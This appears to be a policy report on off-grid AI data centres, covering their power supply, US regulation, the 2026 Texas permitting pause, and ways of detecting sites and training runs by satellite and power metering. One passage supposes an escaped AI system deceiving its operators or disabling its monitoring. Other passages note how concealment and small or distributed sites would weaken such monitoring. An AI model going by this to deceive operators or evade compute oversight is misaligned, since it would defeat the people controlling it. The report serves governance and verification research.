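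Going off the grid can make entry harder for a newcomer. According to Holbrook and colleagues, a developer could once apply for a grid connection and prepare a credible site for a few million dollars. An off-grid developer has to pay large deposits on generators. Lenders first want a contract with a reliable customer, the customer wants a believable opening date, and the developer can't give one until it has paid for the generators. Companies with their own capital can avoid this problem. Holbrook and colleagues add that cheap grid connections for gigawatt sites no longer exist, so the grid has lost much of its advantage for newcomers.

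The companies that supply the power are more varied than those that use it. VoltaGrid, Williams and Chevron sell electricity to data centres or build plants for them under long contracts, so some of them can in practice cut off the supply, as a utility can. They have much less reason than a utility to do so, since their contracts often penalise them for outages, and they don't answer to a public utility commission as a local monopoly does.

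### Colossus 1, from trailers to the grid

Colossus 1, in Memphis, set the pattern for running data centers on gas until they can connect to the grid. In June 2024 xAI began bringing in mobile generators from VoltaGrid, and by early September it had switched on the first group of chips.

Training AI models strained the turbines. Thousands of chips training a model together start and stop calculating at nearly the same moment, so the site's power demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Such swings twist the shaft between a turbine and its generator and wear it out early. xAI installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings.

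Colossus 1 has since connected to the grid, and its generators can serve as backup. xAI has used the same method on a larger scale at Colossus 2.

Other developers have more formal plans to do the same. Meta's 813 small gas generators in El Paso, Texas, will operate off-grid for five years and may then connect to the grid. BloombergNEF warns that "temporary" plants could stay in use after serving their original purpose, because keeping a plant running may be cheaper once its owner has paid for it.

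### When the turbines stop

In July 2026 the gas turbines at an off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours, according to Axios. The site was probably Vantage's in Sterling, the only off-grid data centre in the state that Thomas lists as operating. The outage showed that on-site turbines can fail together, although the computers ran on backup diesel generators. Smoke from Canadian wildfires had already polluted the air, and residents complained of burning lungs.

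Axios repeats reports that the Abilene site went offline for days at a time because of trouble with power and cooling equipment. These stoppages are weak evidence about off-grid supply, because cooling can fail at any data centre and Abilene uses both grid and on-site power.

Holbrook and colleagues have seen developers plan for off-grid sites to have power 99 to 99.9 per cent of the time, which means roughly 9 to 88 hours without power a year, compared with about 6 on the average American grid. The developers plan for about a tenth as much downtime once a site connects to the grid. For a gigawatt site, 88 idle hours a year would waste about $52 million of spending on chips and buildings, or 1 per cent of the cost of computing in the earlier worked example. Waiting one year for the grid would lose as many hours as a century of outages at that rate. Chatbot customers may tolerate outages less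 than this calculation implies.

### Will developers stay off the grid?

SemiAnalysis, the firm that employs Holbrook and colleagues, expects behind-the-meter power to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. It sells data on this market, but it has better evidence than press releases. Canary Media, however, cites Global Energy Monitor research finding that most gas projects tied to data centres have yet to confirm that they have turbines. Both can be right, since many projects have no orders while a smaller number have large ones. Even a binding order does not guarantee that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues describe a growing resale market for turbines whose original projects failed.

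Sceptics include people who build off-grid sites. Joule's chief executive, Brock Andrus, agreed at a conference in April that such projects would probably be a small fraction of the market, and said his customers still wanted a grid connection as a "safety net". That is fairly strong evidence, because he benefits from enthusiasm about off-grid power. Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate* reports that Tim Hade, of the energy company Voltus, considers SemiAnalysis's forecast of 40 gigawatts by 2028 a fantasy. He expects data centres to find more room on the existing grid by using less power at busy times.

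Jigar Shah, an energy investor, told Axios that off-grid power was "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and that much of the planned capacity would never be built. The stalled projects support his doubts about the planned total, but the capacity already operating is harder to dismiss. Cleanview estimated in June that operating capacity could reach 5 to 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

Developers also argue that private power protects other customers. Toby Neugebauer, then Fermi's chief executive, said that an off-grid site spares households the cost of serving it, and Amazon makes a similar claim about its Texan campus, according to Webb (2026), in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*. Google's head of data centre energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, replied to Neugebauer that an isolated site has to build spare generators that sit idle most of the year, when they could have supplied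 the public at the data centre's expense. Google is nevertheless the customer for a 933-megawatt off-grid gas plant in Texas. At another Texan site, it will instead get power quickly by connecting an 850-megawatt data centre to a large solar and wind development, according to Cleanview's *Google Is Proving You Don't Need On-Site Gas*.

Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, takes the trend more seriously than Shah does and wants governments to reverse it. He runs a utility watchdog that promotes renewable energy, and he objects that off-grid sites usually burn gas for all their power, whereas the grid gets about 40 per cent of its power from gas. He blames slow utilities for driving developers off the grid. He proposes connecting data centres faster if they pay for their power in ways that lower other customers' bills. He expects utilities to resist this at least as hard as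 developers, because it would threaten the utilities' profits.

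## What governments can require of a data centre that makes its own power

A data centre that wants grid power needs a utility's approval, and governments use that approval to impose conditions, collect information and reserve the right to cut the supply. A site with its own power plant and no grid connection avoids most of these controls, but laws on land, pollution, fuel and companies still apply. Governments have a good chance of preventing construction with these laws, but using them to stop computers that are already running is slow and clumsy.

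### What a grid connection lets governments do

Singapore's government decides how much new data centre capacity to allow and makes companies apply for a share. One round offers at least 200 megawatts, with more possible for projects that use new sources of green energy. Ireland's regulator requires a new data centre to provide new generating capacity, both renewable and able to run on demand, so an Irish data centre may have its own power plant in order to comply.

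Texas combines approval with disclosure and curtailment. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to customers that want at least 75 megawatts from the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state. Applicants must disclose any similar requests elsewhere in Texas, make a financial commitment and show that they control their site, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). They must also disclose any backup generators that could carry at least half their load. Developers had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt, to join Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study of large users.

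When power is so short that Texas utilities have to black out customers, the law also requires them to include new large users that are not critical. Before blackouts become necessary, ERCOT will be able to tell large users with backup generators to take less power from the grid. A data centre can comply by starting its generators and keeping its computers on, so the owner still decides what happens to the computing.

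The public utility Hydro-Québec has stricter rules for blockchain computing, which is mostly cryptocurrency mining. Businesses that devote at least 50 kilowatts to it pay a special tariff. The utility can make them cut their demand to 5 per cent of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. It can also revise what a customer owes for its connection if it discovers within five years that the customer is doing undeclared blockchain computing.

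If a utility imposed the same limits on a gigawatt AI data centre with no backup power, the owner would lose up to 285,000 megawatt-hours of computing a year. That would waste about $170 million, or 3 per cent of the yearly cost of computing, at the earlier figure of $590 per megawatt-hour for idle chips and buildings. Generators to cover the cut would cost about $90 million a year before fuel, at Vernon's price of $800 per kilowatt. Strict curtailment terms can therefore encourage owners to buy generators that let them keep computing when the utility cuts their supply.

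The European Union's rules focus on disclosure. Operators of data centres with 500 kilowatts or more of computing equipment must report their energy use, water use and waste heat to an EU database every year. This duty depends on the data centre's size, not its source of electricity, so it still applies to a data centre that leaves the grid.

At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, these thresholds correspond to about 40 H100s in Québec, 400 in the EU and 58,000 in Texas.

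### When US federal electricity law applies

According to a legal guide on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity in the United States only when it is sold for resale or transmitted in interstate commerce. Interstate transmission can include a power plant's connection to the grid, even if the site uses that connection only for backup.

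A company that runs its own data centre from its own power plant sells nothing to anyone, so there is no sale for resale. If the site has no grid connection, there is no interstate transmission either, and FERC has no authority over the electricity. The guide compares this with two other ways to set up a 200-megawatt gas plant beside a data centre:

| Arrangement | Sale for resale | Grid connection | FERC's authority |
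|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns the plant and the data centre | No, there is no sale at all | No | None |
| A separate company sells all the plant's output to the data centre | Probably not, because the data centre uses the power itself | No | Probably none |
| The plant sells to the wholesale market, and the data centre buys from its utility | Yes | Yes | Full |

Many large projects have a separate power supplier, so their position is less certain. FERC considers how an arrangement works in practice as well as what the contracts call it. The guide suggests that the two companies could form a joint company to own both the plant and the data centre, as long as it is more than a legal shell. This is rarely an issue in most of Texas, because ERCOT's grid is almost entirely separate from other states' grids and FERC has little authority over it.

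States regulate electricity sales that fall outside FERC's authority, and many give the local utility a monopoly on selling electricity to the public. A company that sells power to a single data centre may infringe that monopoly or be regulated as a utility.

Some states have loosened these rules. In 2025 New Hampshire exempted off-grid suppliers from regulation by its utility commission, but they still need environmental, health and safety permits, according to Latitude Media. The state's utilities won a clause that confines each private system to private land and forbids it to cross a road. Nobody had used the law by January 2026. The head of a local clean-energy group cited costly land and a shortage of gas pipelines as obstacles, which changes to electricity law would not fix. Utah now lets large users arrange their own generation if the utility can't meet their needs. The American Legislative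 Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has approved a model bill to loosen such rules.

In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the DATA Act, a bill that would exempt self-contained power systems from the Federal Power Act, the source of FERC's authority over electricity. The bill would change little for a company that supplies only itself, which FERC already does not regulate, but it would let specialist suppliers sell to an off-grid data centre without worrying about how FERC might interpret the contract. Unless Congress passes it, those suppliers have to rely on drafting their contracts carefully. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that promotes such laws, accepts that the great majority of data centres would stay connected to the grid even under such a law.

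### Rules for sites that stay connected

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has been writing rules for data centres that combine their own power with a grid connection. In November 2024 it rejected an agreement that would have let an Amazon data centre beside the Susquehanna nuclear station in Pennsylvania take 480 megawatts directly from the plant, up from 300. Opponents claimed the deal could shift up to $140 million a year in grid costs to other customers.

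In December 2025 FERC, the US energy regulator, accepted in principle that a data centre with its own generation could buy guaranteed grid capacity for only part of its demand. It told PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of 13 states, to offer clear terms for this. Mondaq (2026) gives the example of a 500-megawatt data centre with 450 megawatts of its own generation. It could pay for 50 megawatts of guaranteed grid capacity instead of 500, which might save tens of millions of dollars a year. But if its own plant failed, it could count on the grid for only a tenth of its needs.

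In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. All six had filed proposals by the beginning of December, and FERC was still considering them, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). PJM's proposals are the most sweeping. Customers who accept an interruptible connection would have to show that they can reduce their power use within five minutes. If a customer failed to do so, PJM would suspend the service for 120 days, and it would end the service after a second failure. PJM would also let a customer subtract at most 50 megawatts of its own generation when calculating how much grid service it must pay for.

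New York's grid operator would treat sites within two miles of each other as one when deciding whether they reach its 50-megawatt threshold, which would make it harder to avoid the rules by splitting up a data centre. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, would offer a service that cuts off users' grid power whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour, so few data centres could use it without their own power supply.

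Another PJM plan shows how little freedom a grid operator has to choose whom to cut off. In an emergency, PJM wanted to first disconnect large users that had not arranged new supply to match their demand. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM could still set up a register of large users, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC commissioner David Rosner said that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that the states would have to make that rule.

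### How Texas paused its data centres

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission of Texas to audit every data centre waiting for a grid connection, and to approve no more until they had finished. By then, large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. Applicants had to disclose their owners, financing, water use, expected electricity use and any power plants on site, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026).

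Abbott described this as a pause on all new data centres, but ERCOT said it could stop only grid connections of 75 megawatts or more. Data centres building their own power plants could carry on, as could smaller ones, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Projects in the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid could also continue. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a legal article written the day after the order, advised developers who wanted to open quickly to consider ways of doing so without ERCOT.

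Seven weeks later, on 21 September, Abbott closed the gap by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air and water permits, to halt all permits for data centres until ERCOT completed its audit. The order also covered separate companies that were building power plants for data centres. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) says the order may have surprised developers of islanded sites who had expected to avoid the delay. Sites that already had permits, presumably including GW Ranch, could continue.

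TCEQ applied the order unevenly. Two campaign groups counted 35 TCEQ actions on data centre permits over the following weeks, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (2026). The day after Abbott's letter, TCEQ posted notices of preliminary approval for three major projects, including Nexus's self-powered campus at Hubbard. Abbott's office replied that he had paused approvals but not the processing of applications, and that TCEQ had approved nothing. Most of the 35 actions were processing steps, but 11 were approvals of stormwater plans for construction. TCEQ later replaced its automatic filing system with paper forms, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

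TCEQ was issuing permits again by 16 November. SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion data centre at its Starbase site in south Texas, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. Developers of self-powered sites had therefore lost at most eight weeks, while those who needed the grid had lost almost seventeen and were still waiting.

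The gap in August existed because ERCOT's authority was limited, and Abbott closed it with just a letter. A determined government can quickly halt self-powered projects that still need its permits. However, neither pause let the state stop a data centre that was already running on its own power.

More restrictions may follow. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the governor's election on 3 November, has promised to pause data centres until the legislature passes stricter laws. Texas regulators have also asked the legislature to make data centres register with them, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*. If that requirement covered self-powered sites, the state would have its first list of them.

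### What still applies off the grid

A local authority can often refuse to rezone land for a data centre, wherever its electricity comes from. Texan counties, however, have almost no power to zone land, and many of the largest off-grid projects are on remote ranches in Texas.

Gas plants also need air permits. Under the federal Clean Air Act, the owner of a large plant needs one permit to build it and another, renewed every five years, to operate it. A regulator can take an owner to court for breaking the permit conditions, but the generators may run for months in the meantime. A solar site with no generators needs no air permit, while a reactor needs the much stricter nuclear licences described earlier.

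Pipelines give governments more leverage because most gas-powered sites can't open without them. In July 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected the pipeline that would have supplied the fuel cells at Oracle and OpenAI's Project Jupiter campus. The official manages state-owned land, so New Mexico was probably using its rights as a landowner rather than any authority over electricity. Axios reported that the decision could contribute to a delay of years, so the developers may have replaced a wait for the grid with a wait for gas.

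A state can't always block a pipeline in this way. FERC approves pipelines that carry gas between states, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a company with FERC's approval can take the land it needs, even from a state government. A developer can therefore avoid FERC's regulation of electricity but still need a pipeline that FERC must approve.

Once the gas is flowing, a supplier that cut it off would have to pay damages for breaking its contract, so a government that wanted to stop the supply would need a law or an emergency order releasing the supplier from that contract. Diesel is harder to control because an owner can buy it from many suppliers and store it on site.

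Cutting a data centre's fibre-optic cables would almost immediately stop it from serving customers. It would disrupt the training of an AI model much less, because training can continue on data already stored at the site. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the US president can close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Using that power on a data centre's cables would be new and would probably be challenged in court.

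Other American emergency powers are poorly suited to this purpose. The Energy Secretary can order power plants to run during an electricity shortage, but Congress designed that power to keep electricity flowing. In a declared national emergency, the president can also freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, but this would be more useful against a foreign-owned data centre than an American one.

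Governments can use company law and the courts against any data centre, whatever its power source. The owner of a large data centre has directors, lenders, customers and bank accounts. A court can order the company to stop, fine it heavily if it disobeys and jail executives who defy the order. Officials can also get a warrant to enter. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that even workplace safety inspectors need one if the owner refuses to let them in.

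A court can only enforce laws that exist, and no American law requires a licence to run a large amount of AI computing. An owner who follows the rules on land, pollution and safety may therefore have done nothing that a judge could stop. The lack of a licensing law limits the government more than the absence of a utility does.

### Using energy law for AI safety

Some people who work on AI safety propose using energy law to fill part of this gap. The operator of a very large data centre would have to disclose its owners and main customers, say whether it trains or runs the most advanced AI models, and explain how to shut it down. Auditors would check the answers. Operators who complied could get faster grid connections, better tariffs or more secure supplies. They would also have to report later changes, such as new chips or extra backup generators. In an emergency, the authorities could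 order a cut in power.

A body with the right expertise, rather than the grid operator, would judge whether an AI model was dangerous, and the utility would act on its decision. Utilities already work this way with building safety, since they often can't connect a new building until an inspector has approved its wiring.

Supporters of physical controls argue that they would fail for different reasons from software controls. An AI system that had escaped its operators' control might deceive them or disable its monitoring software, but to keep running it would still need electricity, fuel, cooling and help from staff. Having to secure these would give people more time to notice and respond. Supporters accept that energy law would do little about computing that is small, hidden or abroad.

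If the rules applied only to grid connections, they would give developers another reason to leave the grid. Supporters therefore want to consider similar duties for private gas turbines, reactors, large batteries, power lines and fuel contracts. New private plants might need an AI safety review, and an emergency order could cover on-site power as well as grid power.

Private generation would make the proposal much harder to enforce, because no utility could carry out the order. The government would then be regulating AI computing directly, with the power plant as a convenient point of enforcement, and would need a new law that explicitly allowed this.

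The Texas audit offers some support for the disclosure part. Abbott ordered it partly because some data centres had ignored an earlier state survey of their water and electricity use. After he made approval depend on the answers, 93 per cent of 465 projects responded within about three months. But the audit covered projects that wanted a grid connection, and it collected information about water, power and ownership, not about what the computers would do. A government would have less to offer an off-grid developer in exchange for the same information.

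Critics fear that officials who could identify a data centre's customers and cut off its power would abuse these powers, for example to harm political opponents or help a favoured company. Supporters suggest restricting the powers to declared emergencies, with time limits, written records and independent review. Events in Texas give some reason to worry about whether these safeguards would work. The governor halted approvals across an entire industry by letter three months before an election, although his stated reasons were electricity bills, water and the grid.

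Cutting the power could also harm people who have nothing to do with AI, because the same building may hold hospital records, payment systems or telephone equipment. Operators could list in advance which computers run critical services and put them on separate circuits. This would be easiest at campuses built for a single AI company, because they are less likely to house other services.

Strict rules might drive companies abroad. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a six-month delay reduces an American data centre's value by about 3.5 per cent, which is roughly the Emirati site's lead. A quick disclosure form would probably not change where companies build, but a six-month review might. The US government could still influence foreign sites through its export controls on chips.

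Energy regulators may also lack the authority or the will to take part. FERC would not let PJM choose which customers to disconnect first, even to protect the grid, so a grid operator would have little chance of being allowed to do so for AI safety without new legislation.

### Data centres in orbit and at sea

A few companies hope to put data centres beyond national territory, but they would still need a government's permission. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to let it operate up to a million solar-powered satellites as data centres. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments must authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space, and the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. For an American company, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses the launch and the FCC licenses the radio links. After launch,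 officials could not enter the data centre, so they would have to act against the operator or its ground stations. At sea, a country has sovereignty up to 12 nautical miles from its shore, and out to 200 it has the exclusive right to authorise platforms built for economic purposes. Farther out, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner could choose a country with few rules on computing. The owner's home government could still prosecute the company, and the country that controls the chips could refuse to export them.

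## What outsiders can see of a self-powered data centre

A government can apply its laws only to data centres it knows about. A site that leaves the grid disappears from the utility's records, but satellites can photograph the power plant it uses instead. At a large site, the plant probably reveals more than the utility's records would have. A small site is hard to find however it gets its power.

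### How researchers find data centres

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually start with a company announcement, a news report or a social media post, then look for the data centre in satellite images. Cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse. When The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to Amazon's in Indiana.

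Cooling equipment also indicates a site's size, as it did at Huawei's Horinger data centre. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type and its fans, then calculates:

power of the computing equipment = (number of cooling units × capacity of each) ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects four-fifths of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Confusing one type of cooling with another can cause much larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of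 chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Outsiders can get some of the missing information from permits. Almost every data centre has diesel backup generators, which often need a state air permit. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes finding 312 pages about OpenAI's Abilene site in a Texas permit database, filed under the name Longhorn Data Center. Publicly traded companies may also give a project's exact capacity and opening dates in investor reports. It is harder to learn who uses the chips, because AI developers often keep their rental deals secret.

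In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44 per cent, across 86 sites. The estimate for 3 December was 46 per cent, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

The data centres that Epoch AI does not cover are not necessarily hidden, because it gives priority to the largest sites, mostly covers the United States and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. Sales records account for more of the world's chips than photographs do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing which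 company owns the chips does not show which building they are in.

### Checking what companies say

Satellite images are particularly useful for checking claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests this on two data centres, one under construction in the United Arab Emirates and one operating in Memphis.

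The Emirati company Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman. A free satellite image from the day before supports the claim. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

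Images of the Memphis site, xAI's Colossus 1, show three substations. The local utility had said that one would supply about 150 megawatts. Another was roughly the same size, so an analyst could infer that it would supply about as much, and the utility's plans confirmed this. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

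Images of xAI's on-site power plant gave outsiders information that the utility could not. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After a public outcry, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

An ordinary photograph shows how many turbines a site has but usually not which ones are running. A thermal image can show this because running turbines give off heat. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, had a photographer fly over Memphis with a thermal camera and found more than 30 turbines running without permits, according to *Inside the reporting* by the news organisation Floodlight. Floodlight then sent a drone to Colossus 2's gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and its article *'A different set of rules'* reports that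 more than a dozen turbines were running there without permits. The drone footage dates from late January 2026, nearly two weeks after the US Environmental Protection Agency had repeated that such turbines need a permit first.

Thermal cameras on satellites could do the same without anyone flying over the site. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched one that can pick out details about 3.5 metres across. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings whose temperature hardly changes between day and night, because the chips inside run constantly. They think ordinary satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

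### How visibility falls with size

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data centre can be before a search would miss it. They conclude that satellites reliably detect undisguised sites above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may fail to detect smaller ones. (At the 1.3 kilowatts per chip used earlier, 10 megawatts would run about 7,700 H100s.)

Their reasoning depends on the cooling equipment:

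| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found | Data centres at least this large worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

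Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, which need not look unusual from the outside.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from a test of a program, written by Joshua Clymer, that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort, or an intelligence agency's equipment, might reveal smaller sites. The Federation of American Scientists, by contrast, considers satellite images most useful for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and poorly suited to finding a data centre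 that nobody has reported. Ten megawatts may therefore be the limit for recognising a data centre once someone has a reason to look at it, and the limit for finding one in a whole country is probably higher.

Searchers also have many more buildings to check when they look for smaller data centres, because these outnumber large ones and far more ordinary buildings resemble them. Suppose a program wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand. If 10,000 ordinary buildings resemble a data centre, inspectors would have ten false leads to follow up, but if a million do, they would have a thousand, with only a few real data centres among the flagged buildings.

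This is a serious problem for proposed treaties, because many would apply to much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten list one proposal that would monitor any group of 16 or more H100s. Two others would require a licence above 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, or about 50 and 500 H100s at the speed Epoch AI assigns to each chip (about 2 × 10^15). No satellite search could enforce limits this low. A treaty body would have to rely mostly on owners declaring their chips and on tracking new ones from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking could work because so few companies make the chips. If it did, the body would need to search for undeclared chips only once, when the treaty began.

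### What changes when the site makes its own power

A utility can see that a customer draws a constant 10 megawatts, but it can't tell from this that the customer is a data centre, because smelters, paper mills and university campuses can use as much. A customer drawing 100 kilowatts would be one of millions. A self-powered data centre leaves no utility record of its consumption. Such a record would have helped to narrow a search, but it would not have shown that the customer was a data centre.

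Researchers, journalists and foreign governments can rarely read those records, so the host government loses the most information when a site leaves the grid, unless it already requires data centres to report their electricity use. The loss may be temporary, because Epoch AI expects sites with their own power almost always to connect to the grid eventually. Most will therefore still have a substation.

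Outsiders can see a self-powered data centre's power plant. Cleanview used satellite images to count nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two sites and to identify six other self-powered projects that were close to completion. Air permits often list the models and capacities of the turbines, which helps analysts work out how much computing a site could run. The plant can also indicate when computing starts. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI's researchers concluded that 110,000 Nvidia chips were operating at Colossus 2, based on Musk's posts and their judgement that the batteries looked finished and the turbines connected. People living a few hundred feet from Vantage's turbines in Virginia compare the noise to jet engines.

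These examples are all large. At 10 megawatts, close to the limit of satellite detection, the energy source matters more.

By the ratio worked out earlier, a solar site would need about 43 megawatts of panels. They would cover about one square kilometre (250 acres), roughly 500 times the area of the building that holds the computers, and would show clearly even in free satellite images, whose pixels are ten metres across. But solar farms of this size are common, so to recognise the site as a data centre, an analyst would have to notice its unusual features: a large battery, a small building with heavy cooling and perhaps no line to the grid.

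A gas plant takes up little space. One turbine of the kind used at Colossus 2 could supply the whole site, and smaller engines could look like backup generators in a photograph. Heat is a better clue. If the plant turned 35 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, it would burn about 29 megawatts of fuel. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat at the site, almost three times as much as the same data centre would release on grid power. The generators would also be hot day and night, unlike backup generators, which are cold most of the time.

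Using gas would also leave records. If its consumption is scaled down from the estimate for GW Ranch, the site would burn 1.3 to 2.6 million cubic feet a day, so its supplier would know about it. If it burned diesel instead, it would need nearly 70,000 litres a day, or about two tanker lorries. The owner would normally need an air permit, but the public might not hear of it. The Texas Tribune reports that dozens of Texan data centres have used minor permits more often associated with dry cleaners. At Abilene, developers built ten gas turbines and 62 diesel generators with little or no public notice. The regulator had the paperwork for these sites, so an official could have found them more easily than a neighbour could.

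A 10-megawatt microreactor would probably be the hardest of the three to spot from above, but also the hardest to build without the authorities knowing, because of the licences and fuel accounts described earlier. A government would learn from those records where the reactor was and probably who was buying its electricity, but not what the computers were doing.

### Recognising training from the power supply

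A government might want to know whether a data centre is training an AI model or only using one to answer customers' requests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes measuring the site's electricity use many times a second. Training causes power swings like those at Colossus 1, typically about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Answering customers' requests produces no steady rhythm because the requests arrive at irregular times.

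In practice the rhythm of training drifts, for example when one overheated chip makes all the others wait. To allow for this, the method divides a five-minute record into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strong each frequency is in every piece, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. If that frequency stands out enough, the program reports training. Kimpson and colleagues set the cut-off so that the program gave a false alarm for 1 per cent of records in which customers' requests replaced the main training run.

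The method was tested on simulated data centres, with 200 records of each kind for every amount of drift. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected every run at low and moderate drift and 96 per cent at the most extreme. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98 per cent of training runs with no drift, but only 23 per cent at a moderate level.

Training may be harder to detect in real data centres than in the simulations, where one training run accounted for 90 per cent of the AI equipment's peak power. No one has yet tried the method on measurements from a large site. The program also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle can set it off. Even at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a site checked every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day without doing any large-scale training, so an inspector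 would have to consider many records together before accusing anyone.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Utilities' billing meters typically record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour, far too slowly to show the rhythm. The inspecting body would therefore have to install its own meter even at a data centre on the grid. It could also do so at an off-grid site, since a meter can measure the current from a private power plant just as well. Kimpson and colleagues, like Koopmanschap and Barten, expect deliberate concealment to weaken power monitoring. The inspectors would also need a legal right to enter the site and leave a meter there, and someone would first have to tell them where the site was.

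## Spreading computing over many small sites

A solar field with batteries or a microreactor could give a small data centre ten megawatts of constant power. The largest AI models take far more computing to train than one such site could supply, so small sites would spread out training only if they could work together. A ten-megawatt site could run roughly 7,700 H100s, which would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in 100 days if they averaged 30 per cent of their top speed. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Thirteen such sites could match it in 100 days if splitting the work between them did not slow it down.

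### How separate sites train one model

An AI model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts a little at a time. In data-parallel training, every site holds a complete copy of the model and repeats the same steps:

1. The sites divide a batch of training text between them.
2. Each site works out how to change the parameters so that the model would predict its share of the text better. This list of changes is called a gradient.
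3. The sites exchange and average their gradients, and each makes the same change to its copy.

The sites have to wait for each other at every step, and the gradient contains a number for every parameter. Epoch AI calculates that a 10-gigabit-per-second business internet connection could carry the gradients of a 560-million-parameter model in a second, but leading models are more than a thousand times larger.

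Companies with faster links between their sites already split training across them. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

### Ten gigawatts at 23 sites

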